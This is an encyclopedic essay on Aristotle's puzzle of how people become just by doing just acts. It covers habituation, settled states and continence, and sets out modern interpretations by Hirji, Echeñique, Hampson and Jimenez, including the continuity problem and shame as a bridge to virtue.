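# Aristotle's paradox of becoming virtuous by doing virtuous acts

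## Virtue, habit and character in Aristotle's ethics

The Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BC) held that people become just by doing just acts and courageous by doing courageous ones. This is puzzling because it seems that only someone already just could do a just act. Aristotle raised the objection himself and answered it briefly, and his readers still disagree about what the answer requires of the person who is practising. The puzzle also bears on the more recent question of whether anyone could work out what a person would want if they were better than they are, when that person has never gone through the practice that would make them better.

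His main discussion is in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which scholars widely take to be a reworking of his earlier *Eudemian Ethics*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*. The work asks what it is for a human being to live well, and Aristotle answers that it is a lifetime of activity in accordance with virtue. A virtue enables a person to live well, much as good eyesight enables an eye to see well. How people get the virtues is therefore a central question for him. He says in Book II that he is inquiring in order to become good, and that the inquiry would be no use if he learned only what virtue is.

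### How people come by the virtues

Aristotle begins Book II, *Moral Virtue*, by dividing the virtues into two kinds. Intellectual virtues grow mostly through teaching, which takes time and experience. Virtues of character, such as courage, temperance or justice, are settled excellences in feeling, choosing and acting, and they come from habit. He supports this by noting that the Greek word for "of character" (*ethike*) is a slight variation on the word for habit (*ethos*). Habituation is the usual name for acquiring a virtue by repeatedly doing the acts that belong to it.

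Aristotle first argues that nature does not put the virtues in us. A stone falls by nature, and nobody could train it to rise, even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. Nor could anyone train fire to burn downwards. Habit cannot reverse what a thing does by nature, so if nature had fixed people's characters, training would make no difference. But the virtues do not go against nature either, or people could no more be trained in courage than a stone can be trained to rise. Nature makes us able to receive the virtues, and habit completes them. The argument depends on the premise that training does shape people's characters in different ways, which Aristotle supplies only afterwards.

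Aristotle then contrasts the virtues with the senses. We have sight before we use it, and nobody acquired it by seeing many times. But we acquire the virtues by first exercising them, as with the crafts, where people become builders by building and harpists by playing the harp. He adds that lawmakers act on the same belief when they try to make citizens good by forming habits in them. This is weaker evidence, because it shows what lawmakers hope for, and Aristotle grants that some of them fail.

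Aristotle's comparison with crafts also covers how people become bad. Playing the harp produces both good and bad harpists, and building badly makes a bad builder, which is why people need teachers. Likewise, people become just or unjust through their dealings with others, and the same dangers make some people courageous and others cowardly, depending on how they get used to responding. Repetition alone therefore doesn't determine whether someone's character becomes good or bad. Aristotle accordingly ends the chapter by saying that the habits people form from childhood make a very great difference, or rather "all the difference".

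In the following chapter, which Standard Ebooks' *Moral Virtue* gives in an older translation, Aristotle compares virtue with bodily strength. People become strong by eating well and working hard, and the strong are then best able to do both. Likewise, people become temperate by holding back from pleasures, and once temperate they find it easiest to hold back.

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle qualifies his earlier claim that no virtue comes by nature. He accepts that people are in some sense brave, just or self-controlled from birth, but he calls these traits natural virtues and holds that nobody is born with virtue in the strict sense. Children and animals have natural virtues too, but without understanding these do harm, as a strong body that moves without sight falls heavily. On this view, a fearless child does not yet have courage, because the same boldness that leads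 the child into a worthwhile fight will also lead the child onto a dangerous roof.

### What kind of thing a virtue is

Aristotle says that three kinds of thing occur in the soul, namely feelings, capacities and settled states, and that a virtue must be one of them. Feelings include anger, fear, envy, joy and pity. Capacities make us able to have those feelings. Settled states (*hexeis*, singular *hexis*) put us in a good or bad condition with regard to our feelings. Someone who gets angry at every slight is in a bad state with regard to anger, and so is someone whom nothing can anger.

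Aristotle argues that virtues are settled states because they can be neither feelings nor capacities. They cannot be feelings because we do not praise or blame people simply for being angry or afraid, though we do blame them for being angry in a certain way. Feelings also come over us without our choosing them, whereas virtue involves choice. Virtues cannot be capacities either, because nobody is good or bad merely for being able to feel anger, and nature gives us that ability but does not make us good or bad. This argument by elimination depends on feelings, capacities and states being the only options, an assumption Aristotle does not defend.

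A settled state, or *hexis*, is a stable condition of a person that regularly gives rise to feelings and acts. Some translators use the English word "habit", which is a poor guide to the idea; the Standard Ebooks text has "habit or trained faculty". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* objects strongly to this rendering because a habit such as nail-biting is passive and mindless, and a person can pick one up without noticing. It gives the example of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose class is said to have trained him to lecture from one corner of the room by smiling whenever he moved towards it. A *hexis*, by contrast, is a condition in which a person actively holds themselves, and the article likens it to a toy that rights itself each time a child knocks it over. The article also cites Aristotle's *Categories*, where he gives knowledge and virtue as examples of lasting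 states, and heat, cold and sickness as examples of conditions that pass easily.

The objection is right about the English word "habit", because if virtue involves choice, it cannot be a routine that runs without thought. But it does not follow that habituation contributes little. The article also suggests that parental training only neutralises a child's impulses and leaves nature to do the rest, though it notes that Aristotle gives little detail on how the change happens. This suggestion is an interpretation, and a reader can accept the point about *hexis* without it.

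A virtuous person gets feelings and acts right, which Aristotle describes as hitting a mean between too much and too little. The mean is relative to the person. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, a trainer should not automatically order six, which might be too little for the famous wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. The mean is not always mild, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the right amount of anger is in proportion to the situation, and some situations call for great anger. Aristotle says that some acts, including theft, murder and adultery, have no right amount. He defines virtue in full as a settled state that leads to decisions and lies in a mean relative to us, determined by reason in the way a person of practical wisdom would determine it.

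Virtue also differs from skill, though people learn both by doing. A table can be judged good whatever the carpenter was thinking, but a person can do the right sort of act while in the wrong condition, for instance by meaning ill. In Book VI, Aristotle adds that in a craft, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who can't help it. A good speller who misspells a word as a joke is still a good speller. The reverse holds for virtue, since someone who knowingly cheats a customer is worse than someone who miscounts the change. Both contrasts rest on his distinction between making, which aims at a product beyond itself, and acting, where good action is its own end.

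### Decision, the noble and practical wisdom

Decision (*prohairesis*, often translated as "choice") is a desire to do something that results from deliberation about how to reach an end. Aristotle says that we wish to be healthy, but we choose the acts that will make us healthy. In Book III, he describes deliberation as working backwards. A doctor takes healing as given, asks what would bring it about, then what would bring *that* about, and stops on reaching something that can be done here and now. We deliberate only about what our own efforts can affect, which is why no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. A decision therefore involves both thought and desire, and it can go wrong in either.

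The noble (*kalon*) is what is fine or admirable in an act, and a virtuous person acts for its sake. The Greek word also means "beautiful", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects it with Aristotle's remark that nothing could be taken away from a well-made work or added to it. Aristotle lists the noble with the advantageous and the pleasant as things that move people to choose, though for a good person these need not conflict. One of his examples is Neoptolemus, a character in a play by Sophocles, who lets Ulysses persuade him to lie but then changes his mind because he finds truthfulness noble. He acts for a pleasure, but a noble one. Aristotle says that each state of character has its own ideas of what is noble and pleasant, and that the good person judges these correctly.

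Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the ability to see and work out what to do in a particular situation, with a view to living well as a whole. It requires knowledge of particulars as well as general knowledge. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Knowledge of particulars takes experience, so Aristotle thinks a young person can be an excellent mathematician but not practically wise. Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, since a swindler may be very clever.

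Aristotle says that virtue of character makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes the steps towards it right, and he concludes that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom or practically wise without being good. This looks circular for a learner, who begins with neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the development as gradual. Children gain a low-grade form of virtue when their elders repeatedly put them in situations that call for certain acts and feelings. As they come to think for themselves, their deliberation and feelings improve together, and neither is complete without the other. Aristotle extends this prospect only to free males. The account removes the circle if the low-grade form of virtue is enough to start from, and much of the dispute among later interpreters is about whether it is.

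### Four people and a third drink

Aristotle recognises conditions between virtue and vice, and one example is enough to compare them. Four people at dinner have each had two glasses of wine, and each has to be fit for work early the next morning. The host offers them a third glass, which would be too much for any of them. The example is not Aristotle's own, but the desire for drink falls under temperance, which for him covers the bodily pleasures of touch.

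| Character | Wants | Decides | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous (here, temperate) | No third glass | To decline | Declines, with no struggle |
| Continent | The third glass | To decline | Declines, against the desire |
| Incontinent | The third glass | To decline | Drinks it, and regrets it |
| Vicious (here, intemperate) | The third glass | To drink it | Drinks it, and stands by it |

The temperate guest has enjoyed the first two glasses, since temperance does not require abstinence. Allen (2018), in a thesis on Aristotelian temperance, notes that temperate people take bodily pleasures when appropriate and refrain when not. People who shun every pleasure are deficient in a different way, and Aristotle calls them insensible.

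The temperate person and the continent person differ only in their desires. In the chapter headed *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*, Aristotle says that neither would act against reason for the sake of a bodily pleasure, but that the continent person has bad desires and would enjoy giving in to them. This fits his rule in Book II that the pleasure or pain accompanying an act is the test of a person's state. It fits less well with his example there, in which someone who abstains but is vexed at having to is intemperate. By the standards of Book VII, that person sounds continent. Perhaps the vexed person abstains only because, for example, there is no wine left, while the continent person abstains because they follow reason, but Aristotle does not say this.

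The incontinent guest differs from the vicious one in what he decides. Aristotle's incontinent person knows that the act is bad and does it from passion, whereas the vicious person pursues such pleasures on principle. The passion need not be strong. In Book VII, *States of Character Other Than Virtue and Vice*, Aristotle compares incontinent people to those who get drunk on less wine than most. Incontinence can also be impetuous, as when the guest drinks without deliberating first and regrets it afterwards.

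In the same book, Aristotle says that the vicious person has no regrets, which makes vice worse than incontinence. He likens vice to a chronic disease such as dropsy, and incontinence to epilepsy, which comes and goes. Elsewhere he portrays bad people as full of regret and self-hatred. The two descriptions are compatible if, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him, the vicious person endorses each act wholeheartedly at the time but finds over the years that none of it satisfies.

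The virtuous and continent guests both decline the drink, while the incontinent and vicious guests both take it, so an observer could not tell all four characters apart by their actions alone. Aristotle quotes a joke that the people of Miletus are not stupid but do what stupid people do, and he applies it to the incontinent, who are not unjust people but will do unjust things. He thinks they can recover because they still have the right end in view and fail only to act on it. The vicious guest has the wrong end, and Aristotle denies that argument can correct it. He says that in action, as in mathematics, people do not learn the starting points by argument. They gain a correct view of the end through virtue, whether inborn or acquired by habituation.

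## The puzzle and Aristotle's answer

If people gain a correct view of the end only through virtue, a learner has to start practising without one. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considers an objection to this in Book II, chapter 4. He asks what it means to say that people become just by doing just acts. People who do just acts seem to be just already, as people who write correctly are already literate and people who play correctly are already musicians. The objection has five steps:

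1. Anyone who spells correctly is already literate, and the same goes for other crafts.
2. Just acts are related to justice as correct spelling is related to literacy.
3. So anyone who does just acts is already just.
4. Nobody can become what they already are.
5. So nobody can become just by doing just acts.

Aristotle can't accept this conclusion, because he also thinks that no one can become good without doing such acts, and he has already argued that nobody is good by nature. If all of this were true, nobody would ever become just.

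Echeñique (2018), in *Another Dissimilarity between Moral Virtue and Skills*, calls step 3 the "act-sufficiency claim" and suggests that Aristotle's earlier remarks invite it. Aristotle had said that people exercise a virtue in the same acts that produce it. But if a beginner and a virtuous person do the same acts, it is unclear what the beginner lacks.

Suppose a child buys bread and the shopkeeper gives her too much change. Her father notices and tells her to hand back the excess, and she does. Handing it back is a just act, so by step 3 the child is already just. But she would have kept the money if her father had said nothing.

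### Aristotle's reply, step by step

Aristotle first denies step 1, that anyone who spells correctly is already literate. A person can spell a word correctly by chance, or because someone else supplies the letters. People are literate only when they spell correctly out of their own knowledge. Echeñique adds that beginners learn a craft in these same two ways, by trial and error and by following an expert.

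The child in the shop returned the money at the prompting of her father, who knew that it belonged to the shopkeeper. She could also have returned it by chance, for instance by miscounting her coins and leaving the extra ones on the counter. The shopkeeper gets his money back either way, but this doesn't show that the child is just.

Aristotle next denies step 2, that just acts relate to justice as correct spelling relates to literacy. The products of a craft, such as a carpenter's table, have their goodness in themselves, but the quality of an act doesn't settle whether someone did it justly.

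Denying steps 1 and 2 removes the support for step 3 but does not show that step 3 is false. If virtue differs from the crafts, perhaps doing just acts is enough for being just, even though spelling correctly is not enough for being literate. Aristotle therefore needs a direct reason to reject step 3, and he gives one by listing three conditions that a person must meet to act justly or temperately. The person must act with knowledge, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging state.

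The knowledge condition is the easiest for the child to meet, though how easy depends on what Aristotle means. According to a note in the translation on the website Contextus, he requires people to know both what they are doing and that it is right. Echeñique illustrates a weaker requirement with someone who turns down an enormous chocolate cake at a party. To refuse it temperately, they must know that they are refusing a large cake and not, say, a poisoned one. The child meets this weaker requirement if she knows that she is returning money the shopkeeper gave her by mistake. If she must also know that returning it is right, she may be relying only on what her father told her.

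She does not meet the condition about choice, because she returns the money to obey her father. Echeñique connects this condition with Aristotle's remark in Book VII that someone who chooses one thing for the sake of another really chooses the second, and chooses the first only accidentally. A person who refuses the cake to please a girlfriend has chosen to please her, and might have eaten it if she had been away. Likewise, the child has chosen to do as her father says, and would have kept the money if he had told her to.

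Even if she returns the money because it isn't hers, she might not do the same tomorrow, when she is alone and the sum is larger. Aristotle requires a settled state because a single good choice, even one made for the right reason, could be the only one a person ever makes.

The child has therefore done a virtuous act without acting virtuously. A virtuous act is the kind of act a virtuous person would do, regardless of who does it or why. Acting virtuously means doing such an act the way a virtuous person does, with all three conditions met. Similarly, a person can spell a word correctly without doing so the way a literate person does. Step 3 is false because it equates doing a just act with acting justly. Aristotle can accept step 4, that nobody can become what they already are, because the child was not yet just.

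Aristotle then says that, of the three conditions, possessing a craft requires only knowledge, whereas knowledge counts for little or nothing in possessing a virtue. The other two conditions are all-important for virtue, and they come from repeatedly doing just and temperate acts. This is surprising because he has just listed knowledge as a requirement, and in Book VI he says that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom. Perhaps he means the kind of knowledge that people can get without practice, since he goes on to criticise those who try to become good by discussing virtue.

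He compares them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but do nothing the doctor prescribed. Such patients stay ill even if they know exactly what would cure them. The child in the shop is more like a patient who takes the medicine without understanding what it is for. That patient can recover, but only because medicine works whatever the patient thinks about it. Just acts may not work on children in the same way.

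### Whether the learner's act is really just

Some commentators think Aristotle speaks loosely when he calls a learner's acts just. On their view, the three conditions apply to the act as well as to the person, so an act is fully just only if someone does it with knowledge, for its own sake and from a firm state. A learner's act would be just only in a weaker sense. Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, calls this the deflationary reading and finds versions of it in several commentaries, including those of Stewart, Hardie and Joachim. Hirji rejects it, and so does Jimenez, in *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions* (2016).

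Hirji's main argument is that the deflationary reading makes the spelling example pointless. Aristotle uses that example to separate producing a correct result from producing it as an expert does. It would be odd for him to draw this distinction and then abandon it in the next sentence by making a just act depend on a just character. Hirji also points out that Aristotle draws the same distinction in Book VI, where he answers the complaint that practical wisdom is useless because it does not make good people any better at doing virtuous acts. He distinguishes doing just acts from doing them in the condition of a just person. Practical wisdom is necessary only for the second.

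If the child's act is really just, something other than her character must make it so. Hirji suggests that what makes it just is the end at which the act aims, which need not be the goal of the person doing it. Returning the extra change gives the shopkeeper what he is owed, even though the child's own goal is to please her father. On this view, even thoroughly bad people can do just acts. Hirji's example is an unjust man who distributes resources exactly as people deserve, but only to win favour with the powerful. Hirji is inclined to accept this consequence, though she allows that a virtuous act might require some minimal appreciation of its goodness.

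Accepting it seems right, because the deflationary reading gives Aristotle a worse answer to the puzzle. He concludes that people become just by doing just acts. If a learner's acts are only loosely just, this conclusion is only loosely true, and he would still have to explain how such acts lead to real virtue.

The deflationary reading has some support in Aristotle's remark that acts are just when they are such as a just person would do. Taken as a definition, this makes the justice of an act depend on the character of a just person. But Aristotle also says that just people are those who do just acts in the way just people do them, so the two definitions would be circular. Hirji avoids the circle by reading the remark as advice to rely on a just person's judgement to identify just acts. On this view, the father in the shop is better than his daughter at seeing that the act is just, but his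 approval doesn't make it just.

### The harpist and the slave boy

Aristotle discusses a very similar puzzle in *Metaphysics* Book 9 (Θ). He argues there that actuality comes before potency, meaning roughly that a thing can become X only through the action of something that is already X. A human being comes from a human being, and a person becomes a musician through another musician. People also think it impossible to be a harpist without ever having played the harp, because people learn the harp by playing it. Aristotle says this gave rise to the "sophistical quibble" that someone who lacks a science will be doing what the science is about, since a learner does not yet have it.

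Aristotle answers here that when something is coming to be, part of it must already have come to be. It seems, therefore, that the learner must already have part of the science. For example, someone who has played an instrument for a month might know two tunes and be able to tune the strings, so it is not puzzling that this person can play a little.

In the *Ethics* he gives a different answer, which is that someone else can prompt the learner. Someone who writes a word from letter-by-letter dictation need not be even partly literate, and the child who hands back the change need not be even partly just. The two answers are compatible because they apply to different stages of learning. Prompting explains how someone with no share of a skill or virtue can do the right thing at all. The principle about change applies only to people who are already learning, so it cannot explain how they start,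 but it does explain why they eventually stop needing prompting.

The principle is harder to apply to virtue than to the harp, because it is less clear what part of justice would be. The child might return small sums unprompted but still keep large ones, or she might feel uneasy about keeping money that isn't hers and keep it anyway. If these count as having part of the virtue, a firm state can come by degrees. Later in the same chapter of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that people learning a theoretical science by practice theorise only "in a limited sense". This somewhat supports the deflationary reading, since a learner's just acts might also be just only in a limited sense. But the remark is about people's theorising and not about what they produce by it, since a theorem that a student proves as an exercise is still a theorem.

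Plato's earlier dialogue *Meno* contains a related puzzle about inquiry. It opens with Meno asking whether people acquire virtue by teaching, by practice or by nature. Socrates says that he does not know what virtue is, and Meno asks how he can then look for it, or recognise it if he finds it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people can't inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for. The puzzle about becoming just has the same structure, since just people have no need to become just and people who are not just seem unable to begin.

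Socrates answers that the soul already has the knowledge and that learning is recollecting it. To show this, he asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy first doubles the side, which makes the area four times as large. After more questions, he agrees that the side of the new square should be the diagonal of the old one, and Socrates claims to have told him nothing.

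Plato's answer is closer to Aristotle's answer in the *Metaphysics* than to the one in the *Ethics*. Plato thinks the learner already has the knowledge but has forgotten it, and in the *Metaphysics* she already has a part, though only a part, of what she will eventually have. In the *Ethics*, the knowledge can belong to somebody else, so a child can act on what her father knows before she knows it herself. Her father can also resolve Meno's worry about recognition by telling her which acts are just, provided that he is right about them.

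### Hampson on what the objection is

The objection as described so far is that a learner cannot get started, because virtue must come before virtuous action. Hampson (2021), in *Aristotle on the Necessity of Habituation*, says that scholars usually understand it this way, but argues that it rests on a different assumption, that virtue is nothing more than virtuous action. On this reading, Aristotle is defending the need for practice against someone who thinks that doing virtuous acts is already being virtuous.

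On the usual reading, the objector says that before the child in the shop hands over the money, she cannot do a just act, because she isn't just and only a just character could produce one. On Hampson's reading, the objector says that once she has handed it over, she is just, because there is no more to being just than doing such acts, and so she has nothing left to practise. Both objectors accept step 3, that anyone who does just acts is already just, but for these different reasons.

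Several features of the chapter fit Hampson's reading well. Aristotle begins by asking what it means to say that people *must* do just acts to become just, which is a question about whether practice is necessary. If he only wanted to show that a beginner can start, he could have stopped after mentioning chance and prompting. Instead he lists three conditions for acting virtuously and says that two of them come from repeated practice. He thus tells the objector what the child still lacks after returning the change, and how she can get it. The comparison with the disobedient patients, which is an aside on the usual reading, also fits, because their mistake is to think they can do without practice.

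The best evidence for the usual reading is the quibble in the *Metaphysics*, which is about how someone who lacks a science can do what the science is about. Aristotle uses musicians as an example in both places, which suggests that he has the same problem in mind. But he could have used a favourite example for two different problems, and he does not go on in the *Metaphysics*, as he does in the *Ethics*, to say what a learner still lacks after getting something right. Hampson's reading therefore seems to explain better why the *Ethics* chapter continues as it does. The usual reading still describes a real problem, and Aristotle's denial of step 3 answers both objectors. A child can do a just act without being just, so doing the act does not require having the virtue and is not the same as having it.

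Another suggestion, from Masi (2025) in *Habit, Choice, and Action*, is that Aristotle is addressing the worry that virtue is mechanical repetition, to which the learner contributes nothing. Readers might think this because he has put so much weight on repeating the same kind of act. The condition that people choose virtuous acts for their own sake does answer this worry, since nobody meets that condition mechanically. But the objection as Aristotle words it doesn't mention repetition, and the objection would arise even if the child had returned the change only once.

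### Echeñique on virtue and skill

Aristotle compares virtue with the crafts but also insists on a difference between them, and interpreters disagree about whether the comparison or the difference matters more. Russell (2023) sees acquiring a virtue as an everyday case of getting better at something through practice, as builders and musicians do. Echeñique thinks the comparison is misleading about what makes virtue valuable.

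The value of a skill comes from what it produces. Medicine is good because it makes people healthy, and a patient who recovers by luck is as healthy as one cured by a doctor. If virtue were like this, a just character would be valuable only because it reliably leads to good results, such as creditors getting their money. Echeñique tests this with a man who hands his creditor an envelope that he thinks contains a love letter. It actually contains the money he owes, so he has paid his debt. If virtue were like a skill, nothing would be missing, because the creditor has been paid in full. Echeñique argues that for Aristotle something is missing, because the man's knowledge, choice and character would have been part of what made the repayment good.

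Many commentators see a smaller difference between virtue and skill. They take Aristotle to mean that a good piece of craftsmanship requires knowledge in its maker, while a just act requires knowledge and two further things in the person who does it. Echeñique replies that a good product requires nothing in its maker. If an ape happened to type an English sentence without mistakes, the sentence would still be grammatical. Aristotle says in Book VI that chance and craft are in a way concerned with the same objects. Knowledge matters only in judging whether the maker has the craft.

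This is a good argument, and it affects how the reply to the puzzle works. Echeñique finds two independent replies in the chapter. If virtue is like a craft, step 3 fails because people can get things right by chance or prompting. If virtue is unlike a craft, because a just act is not fully good unless someone does it justly, then doing a just act must differ from doing it justly, and step 3 fails again. This reading also explains why Aristotle introduces the contrast with a Greek word meaning "further". He is adding a separate reason, not necessarily strengthening the point about spelling.

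Echeñique acknowledges an awkward consequence of his reading. If the man with the envelope has done something just, then just acts can be accidental, and nobody becomes just by doing things accidentally. He answers that Aristotle must be relying on a distinction drawn explicitly in Book V, between voluntarily doing an unjust act and doing something that merely happens to be unjust. The same distinction applies to just acts. Returning the change can count as practice for the child because she chose to obey her father, but the man with the envelope has practised nothing. Echeñique has to take this distinction from another book, but any reading on which just acts can happen by chance needs something like it.

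He also raises a more radical possibility. Aristotle says that acts are *called* just when they are the kind a just person would do, whereas a person *is* just. Perhaps Aristotle means that an act has no moral worth unless someone does it justly. The child's act would then be worthless in itself, however useful it was as practice. But this reading relies heavily on one verb, and it is hard to reconcile with Hirji's view that giving people what they are owed is already a good aim.

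Russell and Echeñique need not disagree about how people learn. Echeñique accepts the comparison with crafts as an account of learning and rejects it only as an account of why acting virtuously is good. A child could learn justice much as she learns the harp, even though a just act done for the wrong reason lacks something that a tune played by accident does not lack.

The comparison is less helpful in explaining the child's motives. Aristotle says that by repeatedly doing just acts, people come to choose them for their own sake and from a firm state, but he doesn't explain how in this chapter. A child who returns the change a hundred times because her father tells her to might learn only to obey her father. Jimenez argues that learners must therefore already act for the sake of the noble. Hampson replies in *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* that the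 practice itself can change their motives.

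## Whether the learner must already have the right motive

A boy is eating lunch at school next to a friend who forgot to bring any. Their teacher praises children who share, so the boy gives his friend half of his sandwich while she is looking. He does the same many times that year. By the summer he also shares when the teacher is out of the room, because his friend is hungry.

Aristotle would count this as progress towards a virtue, but the progress is hard to explain. Nearly all of the boy's practice was in sharing to win praise. That could have made him keener on praise, so that he shared eagerly when the teacher was watching and ate the whole sandwich when she wasn't.

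### The continuity problem

A virtuous person does virtuous acts for their own sake, because they are noble. If learners act out of fear, for a reward or from obedience, their acts resemble the virtuous person's only outwardly. Repetition should then make them more fearful, fonder of rewards or more obedient, rather than virtuous. This difficulty is known as the continuity problem.

Jimenez calls the difference between how learners act and how virtuous people act the "moral upbringing gap". Liu (2026), in *A Developmental Approach to Virtue and Virtue Ethics*, reports Jimenez's view that the less the two kinds of action have in common, the harder it is to see how repeating the learner's kind could produce the virtuous kind.

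One of Jimenez's examples comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old with no interest in the game. The child does want candy, so the adult offers 50 cents' worth for playing once a week and the same again for winning. As long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually come to care about what chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analytical skill. Jimenez objects that he doesn't explain how this would happen. The boy at lunch is in the same position. As long as he wants only praise, pretending to share would suit him better than sharing.

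### The deflationary answer

According to the deflationary answer, outwardly right acts are enough at first. The boy has to hand over the food, and any motive that gets him to do so is enough until a better one develops. This claim about motives does not depend on the deflationary reading of Book II, chapter 4, according to which a learner's act is not fully just. Someone could hold that the boy's act is fully generous and also that he does not need a good motive at first.

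This answer fits Aristotle's claim in the same chapter that repeatedly doing virtuous acts leads people to choose them for their own sake. If the right motive comes from practice, it seems wrong to require it at the start. In Book X, chapter 9, he says that most people obey because of penalties rather than because an act is noble, and that they need laws to keep up good habits even as adults. This passage supports the answer less, because people who still need penalties as adults have not become virtuous.

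The deflationary answer still has to explain how the better motive develops. One proposal is conditioning, in which the boy associates sharing with praise for so long that sharing itself comes to attract him. Another is familiarity, since Aristotle thinks people come to enjoy what they are used to. Jimenez rejects both. She argues that enjoying a reward is different in kind from enjoying the act, and that conditioning doesn't explain how one turns into the other. Familiarity might lead the boy to enjoy sharing, but not necessarily in the right way. He might like it as part of his lunchtime routine and be annoyed on days when his friend has brought his own food.

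A review of Jimenez's *Aristotle on shame and learning to be good* (2021) in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* defends the familiarity proposal. Children whose parents force them to take piano lessons may get no pleasure from playing at first, but some later enjoy it for its own sake. The reviewer suspects that Jimenez overlooks such cases because she recognises only two kinds of pleasure, appetitive pleasure and pleasure in noble acts. Enjoying using a skill seems to be neither, and it might be similar enough to enjoying noble acts to lead a learner from one to the other.

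The piano example shows that people can come to value an activity for itself after starting it for another reason. But many children take lessons for years and quit as soon as their parents let them. The children who come to love the piano and the ones who quit all become familiar with it, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference.

Harley argues in *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle* that habituation is entirely non-rational and has a more modest goal, which is to make the learner want honour and fear shame. Such a learner understands the noble only superficially, as whatever people honour. Teaching then develops the learner's practical reason and explains why noble acts are noble. Harley compares this with Aristotle's account of science, in which people first know that something is so and later learn why. The boy who shares for praise would therefore be roughly where habituation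 should have brought him.

Harley claims that this solves the continuity problem, because teaching can complete the learner's superficial idea of the noble. But besides supplying an explanation, teaching then has to get someone who wants honour to care about noble acts that bring none, and Aristotle doubts how far argument can change what people want.

### Jimenez on acting for the sake of the noble

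In *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions*, Jimenez argues that learners can act for the sake of the noble before they have a stable disposition to do so. On this view, a boy who shares mainly for praise also shares, on some days, partly because it is a good thing to do. Practice only has to strengthen this second motive, which he already has.

Jimenez's argument combines two passages. In Book II, chapter 1, Aristotle's comparison with builders implies that learners have to do virtuous acts *well*, since building badly makes bad builders. In chapter 4, he explains that doing them well includes choosing them for their own sake. Jimenez concludes that learners must sometimes act with the right motive, at least to some degree.

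A review of *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this argument would leave no difference between learners and virtuous people. The passage in chapter 4 also requires a firm and unchanging state, so if its requirements apply to learners, they too must act from such a state. The reviewer adds that Aristotle distinguishes virtuous acts from acting virtuously precisely to show that learners can do the first without the second.

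This objection seems right about chapter 4. Jimenez needs a reason to apply the condition about motive to learners but not the one about firmness, and the list of conditions doesn't provide it. The chapter helps her even less if Hampson is right that Aristotle meant it to defend the need for practice.

Chapter 1 gives her better support, because Aristotle says there that people become brave or cowardly by getting used to feeling confidence or fear. Practising well therefore involves more than outwardly doing the right thing, since someone who stands firm in terror every time may be getting used to terror. This doesn't show that a learner must love the noble, but it suggests that the learner's state of mind matters.

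Jimenez also has to explain where the learner's good motive comes from, and she answers that people have some attraction to the noble from the start. The *Notre Dame* reviewer replies that, according to Aristotle, nature makes people able to receive the virtues but doesn't incline people toward them. Aristotle's remarks on natural virtue suggest otherwise, but he thinks animals have natural virtues too, and he is unlikely to have thought that animals love the noble.

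The *Bryn Mawr* reviewer asks which mental ability could give a newborn an attraction to the noble. Perception lets a baby register pleasure as good and pain as bad, but the noble is harder to perceive than warmth or milk. If the attraction appears only later, the child must at some point go from lacking it to having it, which is the kind of discontinuity Jimenez criticises in other views. She could reply that an ability can be inborn without showing at birth, like the ability to learn a language, but it would still be unclear what brings out the attraction to the noble.

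### Shame as a bridge to virtue

Jimenez (2020), in *Aristotle on shame and learning to be good*, argues that a sense of shame (*aidos*) provides the missing continuity between learners' acts and the virtue they later acquire. Shame of this kind makes people care about living up to their own ideals and those of others. For example, it keeps a boy from eating a whole sandwich in front of his hungry friend.

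Jimenez argues that a sense of shame does more than replace the desire for praise with a fear of blame, because people who have it want to *deserve* a good opinion. Suppose the teacher praises the boy for sharing when another child did it. He will be pleased if he wants only praise, but uncomfortable if he wants to deserve it. On her view, he listens to the teacher because he can't yet reliably tell for himself what is noble.

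Jimenez's main evidence is Aristotle's discussion in Book III, chapter 8, of conditions that resemble courage. One is the courage of citizen soldiers, who stand firm because of the honours and reproaches their city gives. Aristotle says this condition is the most like true courage because it comes from shame and from a desire for something noble. He gives a lower rank to soldiers who stand firm only from fear of punishment. According to Singpurwalla's (2022) review of *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*, many commentators think Aristotle faults citizen soldiers for pursuing an external reward, whereas Jimenez thinks those moved by shame are already aiming at the noble.

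The text allows both readings, because Aristotle immediately explains that the noble thing these soldiers desire is honour. The passage shows that he sees an important difference between shame and fear of punishment, but it doesn't show that shame leads to virtue. As the *Notre Dame* reviewer points out, Aristotle never says that citizen soldiers are on their way to true courage. They are also grown men, and the *Bryn Mawr* reviewer wonders whether they might be unable to progress further.

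Jimenez also relies on Book X, chapter 9, where Aristotle contrasts people who respond to shame with people who respond only to fear. She takes him to mean that by avoiding what is shameful, learners come to know what is noble, and to love and enjoy it. The *Notre Dame* reviewer accepts that Aristotle's learners have both shame and a love of the noble, but notes that he doesn't say shame produces the love. The love could produce the shame, or something else could produce the love. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that music teaches people to enjoy decent characters and noble actions.

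In Book IV, chapter 9, Aristotle denies that shame is a virtue. He calls it a fear of disrepute and says it is more like a feeling than a settled state, because people blush when ashamed much as they turn pale when they fear death. Raymond, in *Shame and Virtue in Aristotle*, finds this argument weak as it stands, because feeling ashamed at a particular moment is different from having a sense of shame, which can last for years. He thinks Aristotle has a better argument available, which is that virtues lead to decisions and even a lasting sense of shame may not.

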